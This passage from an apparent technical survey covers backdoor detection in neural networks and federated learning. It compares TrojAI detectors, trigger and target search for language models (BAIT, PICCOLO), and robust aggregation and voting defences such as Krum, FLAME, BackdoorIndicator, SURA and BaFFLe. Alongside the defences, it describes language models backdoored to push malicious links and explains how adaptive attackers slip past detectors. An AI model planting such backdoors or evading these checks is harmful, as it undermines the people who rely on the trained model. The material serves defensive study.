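The programme eventually adopted AUC as its main measure. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The table compares the standard version of Huster and colleagues' classifier with the best result from any other detector.

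| Round | Weight classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game playing, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game playing with random layouts, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The weight classifier did very well in one object-detection round and no better than guessing in the next. According to the Purdue team, this is probably because the earlier round used two architectures and one dataset, which suits a classifier that learns from examples, while the later round used more of both. Trigger reconstruction still reached 0.93 in the later round, and it had produced the best listed AUCs, from 0.91 to 0.95, in the nine rounds up to January 2022. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's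 most successful approach, especially for larger models.

NIST's researchers also ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's detector worked well on models from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later detectors worked well on two rounds and reasonably well on the third. All these models classified images, so a detector can fail on new models even when the general task is the same. Adapting detectors from images to text required substantial redesign.

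False alarms were a major problem throughout. A model that often mistakes one class for another can look backdoored, so the test teams tried to train accurate models that also resisted adversarial examples. They excluded models that missed the accuracy requirement. For one language-model round, they accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

These choices made the tests cleaner, but also easier than detecting backdoors in a network. In the decentralised CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, clean accuracy was only about 50% even with the attackers blocked, and many honest nodes had only part of the backdoor. TrojAI used different kinds of models, so its results probably overstate how well the same detectors could work in a network.

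### Searching language models

Searching for a trigger in text is difficult because words are discrete, so a gradient-based search can't change one word gradually into another the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The search adjusts those probabilities gradually, then picks the most likely words. PICCOLO achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers.

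A classifier has a short list of possible target outputs, whereas a chat model's target can be any text. The trigger can also be a long phrase, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about $2\times10^{22}$ five-word phrases, far too many to try.

BAIT, by the same team, avoids this search by looking for the target output instead of the trigger. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed target text, giving it the start of that text tends to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

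1. Take $n$ ordinary prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and add the same candidate token $v_1$ after each one.
2. For every possible next token $v$, average its probability over the prompts. After $k$ tokens, this average is

$$\bar P(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(v\mid x_i,v_1,\dots,v_k).$$

3. Add the token with the highest average and repeat.
4. Do this for every candidate first token, and flag the model if any resulting text keeps a very high average probability throughout.

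For example, one planted target was an instruction to click a malicious link for more information. In a clean model, the text after "Click" should depend on the prompt, but a backdoored model tends to continue with that instruction whatever the prompt. BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step because averages over a small set of prompts can be misleading.

The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. These included three closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and target together.

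A different method, from the research institute SRI, looks for memorised text. For a sequence with beginning $x$ and ending $y$, it computes

$$\text{MS}(x,y)=P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

The ratio is large when $x$ makes $y$ far more likely. A trigger and its target output should have a large ratio if the model has memorised them as a rare pair. The defender generates text from the model and looks for sequences with unusually high scores.

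Both methods had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, but its test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were backdoored, a detector that misses a third of backdoored models would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The round also used a fixed target text for each backdoor. When the target is a kind of behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, the wording changes with each request and BAIT has no single text to find. This may be why Reese and colleagues still consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. They are particularly concerned about triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

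A defender who already has triggered inputs can train a classifier to recognise when a backdoor is active. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this for 40 backdoored language models, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes' average AUC was 0.935. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later. These probes cannot discover an unknown trigger, because they must be trained on examples of it.

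### Why clean accuracy is a poor signal

Every node with labelled data can measure clean accuracy, so it is tempting to reject any update that lowers it. But in *Federated Art Chase*, the backdoor changed final clean accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. A node with 100 labelled images and a model that is 90% accurate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or three points, nearly four times the change it would need to notice. To reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, it would need about 5,600 labelled images. Testing the old and new models on the same images removes some of the noise, but a loss of less than one image in a hundred is still hard to measure.

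An honest update can lower accuracy by much more than a backdoored one. In the earlier example, node A has 90% cats, node B has 90% dogs, and the shared model recognises 95% of cats and 80% of dogs. Suppose that training at node A raises accuracy on cats to 98% but lowers accuracy on dogs to 70%. When node B tests this honest update, it measures a drop in overall accuracy from 81.5% to 72.8%. A rule based on clean accuracy would therefore reject the honest update before a backdoored update that lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

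A large fall in accuracy is a reason to investigate, and checking for one can catch clumsy attacks or attempts to ruin the model. But passing this check is almost no evidence that an update has no backdoor, because backdoor attackers also try to keep accuracy on clean data high.

### What distribution takes away

A company that trains a model on its own machines can inspect the training data for images that share an odd patch and a label, or investigate where suspicious documents came from. Federated learning keeps the data on the clients, so the server cannot inspect it. The server may also lack the clean examples that Neural Cleanse and STRIP require. TrojAI did not focus on inspecting training data either, because the buyer of a model would rarely have access to it, but the buyer would have the whole finished model.

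Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates. If 16 clients contribute to an encrypted sum, the server can search the combined model for a trigger, but if it finds one, it cannot tell which client sent it. The server can then accept the round or discard all of it, including the honest updates. The combined model may also show little sign of a backdoor at first, as in the adapter experiments described earlier.

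When only some clients take part in each round, the server has little history to judge them by. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, the server chose 100 of roughly 80,000 clients each time, so each client would take part about once every 800 rounds. Observing a client ten times would take around 8,000 rounds, while an attacker using model replacement can insert a backdoor in one. In decentralised learning, a node may receive updates from the same neighbours in every round, but it receives those of more distant nodes only after other nodes have averaged them.

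The few examples a node holds can mislead its detector. Suppose a client has only handwritten threes and eights. When Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that turns every image into an eight, it only has to alter the threes, and a short stroke or two may be enough. For any label other than three or eight, it has to alter both digits. The patch for eight may therefore be unusually small, and the detector may flag a clean model as backdoored.

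STRIP can fail in a similar way. If nearly all of a node's clean images are cats, a new cat photograph blended with them will still look like a cat. The prediction barely changes, so the entropy is low and the node flags an ordinary input.

The sender's data can also cause false alarms, since an honest node whose data is mostly from one class can send an update that looks like an attack. TrojAI had similar trouble telling errors from backdoors. Its test teams could leave out inaccurate models, but a network that excludes unusual nodes also loses what it could learn from their data. For example, a hospital that treats rare cases may send the most unusual update, and that update may also be the most useful.

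The models a detector has to classify also change during training. A weight classifier trained on finished models has to assess updates from training rounds 10, 100 and 300, whose weights may differ more from each other than a clean model's differ from a backdoored one's. TrojAI detectors often failed on models from a different TrojAI round, so a defender would have reason to retrain the classifier repeatedly, which requires new labelled examples at each stage.

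Scanning also takes more work in a distributed network. A buyer can spend hours scanning one model before using it. At ten minutes per model, a server that receives 100 updates would need almost 17 hours to scan a single round, and training may last hundreds of rounds. Nodes could share this work, but each would have to trust the others' results.

### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose that 15 honest nodes and one attacker each send an update in every round. A detector catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. The expected numbers per round are

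$$1\times0.9=0.9\ \text{true flags}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 15\times0.2=3\ \text{false flags}.$$

Only 0.9 of the 3.9 flags, about 23%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 6% for half of the flags to be correct.

This detector is about as good as the best ones in several TrojAI rounds. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 20% gives an AUC of 0.93. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models had backdoors, 82% of its flags would be right. The figure drops to 23% only because a smaller share of the models are backdoored.

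Rejecting every flagged update would discard a fifth of the honest updates and still let the attacker's update through in one round out of ten. If the detector's errors were independent, an attacker who tried in ten rounds would have a 65% chance of getting at least one update accepted.

Waiting for repeated flags helps only if false alarms fall on different nodes each time. If errors are independent from round to round, an honest node would average two flags in ten rounds and the attacker nine, so the attacker would be easy to identify. But if unusual data causes the false alarms, the same three honest nodes may be flagged in every round and look at least as suspicious as the attacker.

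A network has one advantage over a lone buyer because several nodes can examine the same update with different data. Suppose two nodes run the detector above, their errors are independent, and they reject an update only if both flag it. Together they catch the attacker 81% of the time and flag each honest sender 4% of the time. On average, that gives 0.81 true flags and 0.6 false ones per round, so about 57% of the joint flags are right, compared with 23% for one node. However, the attacker gets through in 19% of rounds instead of 10%.

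The gain from sharing detection depends on how much the nodes' errors differ. The client with only threes and eights may raise a false alarm about the label eight, but a client with ones and sevens has no data that would lead it to the same mistake. If the sender's data are unusual, both may flag the honest update, and a second check adds little. Clients can use these differences by testing a shared model on private data and voting.

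## Comparing updates with one another

A server that receives many updates in a round can compare them and reject those that differ most from the rest, without needing the trigger or clean data. This method depends on honest updates resembling each other and malicious ones standing out, and neither is certain when the nodes hold non-IID data.

### Distance to the nearest updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed the Krum rule in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it against Byzantine attacks, but it has also become a standard baseline for backdoor defences.

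Suppose that $n$ nodes send updates $V_1,\dots,V_n$ and the server prepares for up to $f$ malicious ones, where $n>2f+2$. Each update gets the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. Krum adopts the single update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it uses the work of more nodes.

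The table shows two rounds with five nodes and a model with two weights. The server is set to tolerate one attacker, so each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates, and Multi-Krum averages the four updates with the lowest scores.

| Node | Update, round 1 | Score | Update, round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| B, honest | (2, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |
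| C, honest | (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| D, honest | (2, 2) | 2 | (5, 4) | 31 |
| E, attacker | (10, 10) | 273 | (2, 2) | 2 |

In round 1, the attacker sends a scaled update. The update's nearest neighbours are D, at a squared distance of 128, and either B or C, each at 145, so its score is the sum, 273. Multi-Krum drops the update and moves the model by (1.5, 1.5), whereas a plain average would have moved the model by (3.2, 3.2).

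In round 2, node D has unusual data, like the hospital with rare cases mentioned earlier, and the attacker sends a small update. Multi-Krum now rejects D's update and accepts the attacker's. Because only four updates remain, the attacker's share of the average rises from a fifth to a quarter.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the rule that counts one more neighbour than the original. This changes the scores in the table but not which updates the rule chooses.

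Counting only near neighbours stops colluders from distorting the comparison. If the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it would choose the one closest to the overall average. Suppose five honest nodes send values near 1, one attacker sends 25 and another sends 5. The average is about 5, so the server would choose the second attacker's value. Krum ignores the 25 when it scores the other updates, so it chooses an honest value near 1.

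Blanchard and colleagues' proof that training with Krum converges assumes that honest updates are independent samples from the same distribution and that they vary little. With 20 nodes, 3 of them attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about an eighth of the gradient's length. Non-IID data break the first assumption and make the second harder to meet.

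Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness without assuming identical distributions. Let $F$ be the combined update, $S$ the set of honest nodes and $\bar x_S$ the average of their updates. The robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le \kappa^*\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

always holds. They give what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum has such a guarantee. For 20 nodes, 3 attackers and $m=17$, their formulas put $\kappa^*$ between about 0.86 and 3.4, and no rule of any kind can go below 0.21. In the worst case, then, the attackers can shift Multi-Krum's result by roughly one to two times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. The more the honest nodes' data differ, the larger that distance becomes, and a small malicious update fits inside it.

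### Clipping and noise

Clipping, unlike Multi-Krum, rejects nobody. With a limit $S$ on length, the server replaces each update $\Delta_i$ by

$$\Delta_i'=\Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right),$$

averages the results, and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight to disturb whatever remains of a backdoor. With a limit of 3, the update (10, 10) in the example shrinks to about (2.1, 2.1). The unusual honest update (5, 4) shrinks to about (2.3, 1.9), so node D keeps some influence.

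The results vary greatly with the attack. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, tested a version called Weak-DP on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients. It reduced the ASR of model replacement from 65.2% to 19.1%. Against an attacker who trains the malicious update to look normal, the ASR was higher with the defence (24.6%) than without it (13.9%). Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 16 percentage points. On handwritten digits it fell by less than half a point, but a backdoor triggered by rare inputs still had an ASR of 85.0%, compared with 88.4% without the defence. Noise that suppresses a backdoor on one task can therefore be too weak on another.

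### Clustering by direction

*FLAME* (2021) combines filtering, clipping and noise. In each round the server goes through four steps.

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of submitted models $W_i$ and $W_j$,

$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert},$$

which is zero when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

2. It clusters the models by these distances and discards the outliers.
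3. It finds the median length $S_t$ of the round's updates and clips any longer update to that length.
4. It averages the remaining models and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma=\lambda S_t$.

The factor $\lambda$ comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much noise is needed to hide one person's contribution. Because the limit and the noise are both tied to $S_t$, they shrink as training converges and the updates get smaller.

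Suppose that the shared model in the example starts at zero, so that each node's model equals its update in round 1. The attacker's update, (10, 10), points in the same direction as (1, 1), so the clustering step has no basis for removing it. The clipping step then reduces its length from 14.1 to the median, 2.2. In round 2, the honest update (5, 4) points in nearly the same direction as the others, so FLAME would probably keep it but shorten it. FLAME is thus gentler than Multi-Krum on a node whose data produce a large update, but it can still discard the update of a node whose data pull the model in an unusual direction.

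Other rules group updates by what they reveal about the training data or about collusion. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai describe a defence called DeepSight, which estimates which labels a client trained on by measuring how the client's predictions differ from the shared model's and how much the weights of each output neuron changed. DeepSight assumes that poisoned training data are less varied than honest data. It clusters the updates and accepts clusters with enough apparently honest members. FoolsGold reverses the usual assumption by giving low weight to clients whose past updates resemble each other too closely, because colluders share an aim while honest clients have different data.

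### How often these rules catch an attacker

Li and Dai trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 clients and strongly non-IID data. The server chose ten clients per round, and one of the ten was always malicious once the attack began. The table gives results from late in training for a pixel-pattern trigger, with their own method in the last row.

| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
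|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 44.2% | 91.3% |
| FLAME | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| DeepSight | 6.0% | 6.1% | 44.7% |
| FoolsGold | 71.2% | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME made the backdoor stronger than it was with no defence, because they rejected honest updates while keeping the attacker's. If a rule keeps six of ten updates, including the attacker's one, it rejects four of the nine honest updates, or 44%. The attacker's share of the average then grows from a tenth to a sixth.

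When the malicious updates differed more from the honest ones, Multi-Krum and FLAME caught all of them and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 9.3% and 13.0%, respectively, though both methods still rejected a third of the honest updates. Their success therefore depends mostly on how different the attacker makes the malicious updates from the honest ones.

FoolsGold caught over 99% of malicious updates when several attackers took part in each round, but it also rejected 30% to 43% of honest updates in those tests. A network's operators would have to know whether attackers work alone or together before choosing between these defences.

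### Direction, signs and adaptive scaling

A backdoored update can have an ordinary length and still push particular weights the wrong way. AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu presented in 2025, checks for this in two ways. It measures how well the direction of each update agrees with that of the shared model. It also compares the signs of an update's most important changes, which show whether each weight goes up or down, with the majority's signs. If most clients change four important weights in the directions (+, +, −, +) and one client changes them in the directions (+, −, +, +), that client agrees with the majority on only half of the signs.

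*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested AlignIns as a baseline on a CIFAR-100 classifier trained by 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, with very unequal data. Across six attacks, AlignIns had an average attack success rate of 11.5%, compared with 81.6% for Multi-Krum and 99.3% for plain averaging. It held four attacks below 1%. For the other two, the average was about 34%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One complete failure in three runs would produce those figures, so an operator who trains a model once cannot rely on the average.

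A fixed test is also easier to anticipate than one that changes with each round's updates. *FAROS* builds on an earlier defence, Scope, that exaggerates the largest changes in every update before comparing them. If $g$ is one entry of an update after normalisation, the server replaces it with

$$g^*=|g|^{\varphi}\,\mathrm{sgn}(g).$$

With $\varphi=2$, the updates (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) become (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), and the cosine distance between them grows from 0.20 to 0.53. Scope uses a fixed exponent. FAROS sets it in each round from $D_t$, the variance of the updates' cosine distances to their common centre:

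$$\varphi_t=1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD_t}.$$

Here $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest exponent allowed and $k$ controls how quickly the exponent falls. The server exaggerates the differences between updates strongly when they lie close together, in case a subtle attack is hidden among them, and less when they are scattered, to avoid rejecting honest nodes with unusual data. It then finds a core group of updates that agree best with all the others, averages them, and keeps the updates closest to this average.

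On CIFAR-10, FAROS had an ASR of 0.5% to 3.4% across three attacks, compared with 1.6% to 5.1% for Scope. Adding only the adaptive exponent to Scope raised the ASR for the attack with rare inputs from 6.0% to 8.2%, while adding the core group as well lowered it to 4.4%. These numbers come from the paper's tables, which disagree with several figures in its text, so small differences between the two methods mean little. The adaptation also has a weakness in principle, because varied honest data increase $D_t$ and so weaken the test in the networks where a small malicious update is hardest to see.

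### Probing each update

A server can also test the models and compare their responses. In an early example, *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) describes a server that alters a few validation images until the clients' models split into two groups with clearly different predictions. If the smaller group is far enough from the larger one, the server excludes it. The server can run this test using only the models' outputs, without seeing their weights.

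In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own, the indicator, before the clients train, and then checks which clients preserve it. The method relies on Li and Dai's observation that planting a second backdoor with the same target label helps an earlier one survive, even if the triggers differ, while ordinary training on clean data gradually erases the earlier one.

1. The server collects images unlike those of the main task, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and gives them random labels from the main task.
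2. It trains the shared model briefly on these images, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and sends the model to the clients.
3. When the clients return their models, it measures each model's accuracy on the indicator images, separately for every label.
4. It rejects a model if the accuracy for any label is above a threshold. That label is probably the attacker's target.

The measurement needs a correction for batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales signals using running averages from recent training data. Clients train on different data, so their running averages no longer suit the indicator images, and the server restores its own saved averages before it tests a model.

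Across 48 combinations of attack method, trigger and starting time on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 34.2%. Its detection rate for malicious updates ranged from 16.8% to 99.2%, and it rejected between 15.0% and 41.4% of honest updates. Even at the best of these rates, a round with one malicious client and nine honest ones would produce an average of 0.99 correct flags and 1.35 false ones.

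A high detection rate does not always prevent a backdoor. In one test with more evenly mixed data, the server caught 89.6% of malicious updates, but the attack success rate (ASR) reached 56.2%. The attacker took part in every round, so the roughly one in ten malicious updates that got through were enough to implant the backdoor.

The method does not need an honest majority because the server tests each model separately. When 60% of the clients in each round were malicious, it caught 93.8% of their updates and kept the ASR to 6.1%. An attacker who knew how the method worked reduced detection to 53.0% and raised the ASR to 39.1%. Adding clipping raised detection to 75.3% and lowered the ASR to 9.9%.

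SURA, which Kim, Cai and colleagues propose, alters each client's model after the client has trained it. The server runs twelve training steps that increase the model's loss on ten clean, labelled images, and records how much the loss rises for each client. It scores these increases with the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse, but counts only those above the median. The server rejects clients whose score exceeds a threshold set in advance on runs without an attack.

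As with BackdoorIndicator, the running averages have to be reset before the measurement. In a controlled comparison, the average ASR was 29.0% without the reset and 0.8% with it.

In the CIFAR-100 tests, SURA's average ASR over the six attacks was 0.53%, compared with 0.29% for an ideal server that knew the attackers and excluded them. SURA rejected 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones. Its clean accuracy was 52.4%, slightly below the 53.3% for plain averaging. MASA, an earlier method of the same kind, needed 500 images for similar protection and had an ASR of 80.1% with ten. SURA had similar results with three other random sets of ten images.

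SURA was much less effective on CIFAR-10, with a different network but the same settings. The average attack success rate was 26.1%, though MASA with 500 images did worse, at 48.7%. SURA works only on networks with batch normalisation. Because it compares each client with the median, it always accepts at least half of them, so it cannot defend against a malicious majority.

The defence depends on keeping its ten images secret. Attackers who adapted to the method without knowing the images had an ASR below 0.4%, but those who knew the exact images and could adapt their updates fully reached 94.9%. The server reuses the same images throughout training, so a single leak could undo the defence. Secrecy would be harder still without a server, because every node would have to keep its own set of images private.

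### When each node can compare only its neighbours

In decentralised learning, each node has to run these comparisons on the few updates it receives. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested thirteen defences this way, some designed for a server and others for networks without one. Its standard setting has 20 nodes with ten neighbours each, and three of the nodes (15%) are malicious.

Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest attack success rate (ASR) among all honest nodes. If 16 honest nodes had an ASR of 5% and one had 85%, they would report 85%, while the average would be under 10%. Their figures show how badly a defence can fail for a single node, but cannot be compared with the averages that other studies report.

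One test compared the two arrangements under the same *Neurotoxin* attack, on a model that recognises six human activities from smartphone sensors. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP (which compares how similar updates are) held the ASR to about 16% to 21%. Bouchiha and colleagues regard this as complete removal of the backdoor. With six possible answers, a clean model would have about the same ASR if the test included inputs from the target class. Clipping, Weak-DP and DeepSight did worse, with an ASR of up to 84%.

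When each node ran the defences on its neighbours' updates, SPP, DeepSight and Weak-DP failed, with an attack success rate close to 100%. Multi-Krum and FLAME gave some protection, but the backdoor was stronger and lasted longer than with a server, especially in larger networks.

Bouchiha and colleagues argue that a node receives too few updates to provide a reliable baseline for what is normal. They add that once the node's own model has absorbed part of the backdoor, malicious updates look more like its own, so comparing them with that model becomes less useful.

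If the links are random, some nodes will also have a larger share of attackers among their neighbours than the network has overall. Each honest node has about a 12% chance of having all three attackers among its ten neighbours, so about two of the 17 honest nodes would receive 30% malicious updates instead of 15%. For those nodes, the minimum value of $\kappa^*$ for Multi-Krum rises from 0.86 to 3. In the networks with three neighbours per node described earlier, Krum's condition $n>2f+2$ fails with even one attacker, because a node has only four models to compare, including its own.

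The data mix mattered as much as the choice of defence. The table gives the ASR of the worst-affected node under *A3FL*, which adapts its trigger during training. ABALANCE, which Bouchiha and colleagues introduce, is a version of BALANCE that adjusts its distance limit to the spread of the models a node receives and tightens that limit over time.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Road signs, IID | Road signs, non-IID |
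|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 23.5% | 38.8% | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| Weak-DP | 22.4% | 40.8% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 37.0% | 77.6% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| FLAME | 40.0% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| DeepSight | 22.1% | 38.6% | 56.0% | 77.4% |
| SPP | 52.5% | 68.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| ABALANCE | 46.4% | 48.6% | 4.8% | 7.4% |

Multi-Krum's performance changed most. On road signs, it stopped the attack almost entirely when the nodes had similar data but failed when they did not, as the five-node example would suggest. Differences between the nodes' data are only part of the problem, because a stronger attack in the same table, IBA, reached at least 67.7% on CIFAR-10 against all thirteen defences, with both IID and non-IID data.

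The results also depended on the shape of the network. Without a defence, the highest ASR under *Neurotoxin* on the activity data ranged from 65.3%, in a regular network of 50 nodes with ten neighbours each, to 97.8% in a ring. It was about 88% to 95% in three irregular networks with hubs or shortcuts between distant nodes. Clipping, DeepSight and SPP all failed to remove the backdoor within 50 rounds in those three networks and in a regular network of 20 nodes with seven neighbours each. In the ring, they removed it in 24, 22 and 16 rounds respectively, although the ring had the highest ASR without a defence.

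Only ABALANCE and UBAR, which also tests incoming models on a node's own data, removed the backdoor in all six networks, and both did so within six rounds. However, UBAR's filtering lowered clean accuracy in one road-sign test with non-IID data, where the least accurate honest node reached 79.5%, while most other defences kept every node above 89%.

ABALANCE had the lowest average ASR over all the tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs, at about 35%, but its ASR varied with ordinary training choices. On road signs, it was 7.4% when nodes trained on 32 images at a time and 57.6% when they trained on 16. FLAME's ASR against *A3FL* on road signs was 36.4% in the table but only 3% to 6% in a separate test with a range of data mixes, perhaps because the attack in that test was shorter. A good result for one of these defences in one network is weak evidence that it will protect another network.

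## Clients test the shared model on private data and vote

Secure aggregation prevents a server from seeing individual updates, so the server cannot compare them. It can still ask clients to test the combined model, since together they hold far more labelled data than the server does. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early version of this defence, clients test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it.

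### A round of voting

1. The server combines the round's updates into a candidate model. It sends the candidate to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the most recently accepted models.
2. Each client runs all these models on its own labelled data and records how the errors in each class changed from one accepted model to the next.
3. The client measures the same changes between the latest accepted model and the candidate. If they are unusual compared with the earlier changes, it votes to reject.
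4. The server counts the votes. If the number of rejections reaches the quorum, it discards the candidate and keeps the old model.

The clients chosen to train in the next round can also vote, which saves a round of communication. A client that finds nothing wrong starts training immediately.

The main overhead is downloading the earlier models. In the experiments, each model was about 10 megabytes, so a history of 20 models came to about 200 megabytes per voter. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes.

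### The outlier score

Let $f$ be the latest accepted model and $f'$ the candidate. For each label $y$, the client calculates two error rates. The first, $e^s_y$, is the share of all its images that belong to class $y$ but get another label. The second, $e^t_y$, is the share that wrongly get the label $y$. The changes

$$e^s_y(f)-e^s_y(f')\quad\text{and}\quad e^t_y(f)-e^t_y(f'),$$

taken over all labels, form a list $v$. With ten classes, the list has 20 numbers.

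The client then compares $v$ with the lists from earlier rounds, using a standard measure called the local outlier factor:

$$\text{LOF}_k(v)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(v)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(v)}.$$

Here $N_k(v)$ contains the $k$ earlier lists closest to $v$, and the density $\rho_k$ is the inverse of a point's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. (The full definition raises very short distances so near-duplicates do not distort the score.) A score near 1 means the new list fits in with the earlier ones. If earlier lists are typically 0.01 from their neighbours and the new one is 0.02 from its own, the score is about 2.

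With a history of 20 models, $k$ is 10, and the client votes to reject if the new score is above the average score of the last five accepted models. The threshold is strict, because a harmless model only slightly more unusual than average exceeds it, so the method relies on the quorum to limit false alarms.

### Why errors in one class may reveal a backdoor

Suppose a client has 500 images, and an attacker has trained the model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The attack also slightly shifts the model's boundary between cars and birds, so it labels six more of the client's ordinary cars as birds. Honest training corrects six mistakes spread over other classes, so clean accuracy has not changed. But two entries in the list, errors on cars and false birds, have each risen by 0.012. In a normal round, most entries might move by 0.002, which is one image.

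This side effect is likely for a semantic trigger, because triggered inputs closely resemble ordinary ones, but much less likely for a corner patch that clean images never contain. Andreina and colleagues designed their test for semantic backdoors and expect other kinds to need different tests.

Attackers can also try to avoid the side effect, but Andreina and colleagues argue that attackers can check errors only on their own data, while the voters have different, private data. This protection is weaker when clients' data are similar, or when a client has too few images of the affected class to measure a change.

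A slow attack might also escape detection. Clients judge each new model against previously accepted ones, so a backdoor that grows in small steps could gradually change what looks normal. The experiments used model replacement, which inserts the backdoor in one large step.

### What the experiments found

In the CIFAR-10 test, 100 clients with non-IID data trained a model that was already more than 90% accurate. In each of five runs, a single malicious client attacked three times with the striped-wall backdoor. No voter had images containing the trigger. The second test used the handwritten characters of FEMNIST and had 3,550 clients.

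The table gives results for client votes alone, with a quorum of five out of ten. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, false alarms | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

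The paper's main result, 100% detection with fewer than 5% false alarms, holds for a history length of 20. Andreina and colleagues chose that length after seeing these results, so an operator with a different task could easily choose a worse one. The sample is also only 15 attacks, and a detector that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 15 about 21% of the time.

The FEMNIST attack had no trigger. The attacker relabelled an entire class, so the model made mistakes on ordinary characters, which a test of class errors should easily detect. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore the better evidence about backdoors.

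Voting reduced false alarms. When the server alone tested the CIFAR-10 models, with a history of 20, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of good ones. A quorum between five and seven gave the best balance, since higher quorums missed more attacks.

The experiments also included an attacker who knew the method and used their own data to keep each malicious update below the rejection threshold. Client votes missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. The server, checking alone, missed 33% under two of the three divisions. These rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each setting was tested with only about nine attacks.

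### When voters lie

Malicious voters can shield an attacker by accepting a bad model, or accuse a clean model to stop training from progressing. Suppose there are ten voters and a quorum of five. Each honest voter independently flags a bad model with probability 0.7 and a good one with probability 0.1. With $m$ liars, the two probabilities of rejection are

$$P_{\text{detect}}=P\big[\text{Bin}(10-m,\,0.7)\ge 5\big],$$

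$$P_{\text{false}}=P\big[\text{Bin}(10-m,\,0.1)\ge 5-m\big],$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of flags from $n$ voters who each raise one with probability $p$. In the first case the liars never flag, and in the second they always do.

| Liars among ten voters | Bad model rejected, if liars shield it | Good model rejected, if liars accuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 0.8% |
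| 2 | 80.6% | 3.8% |
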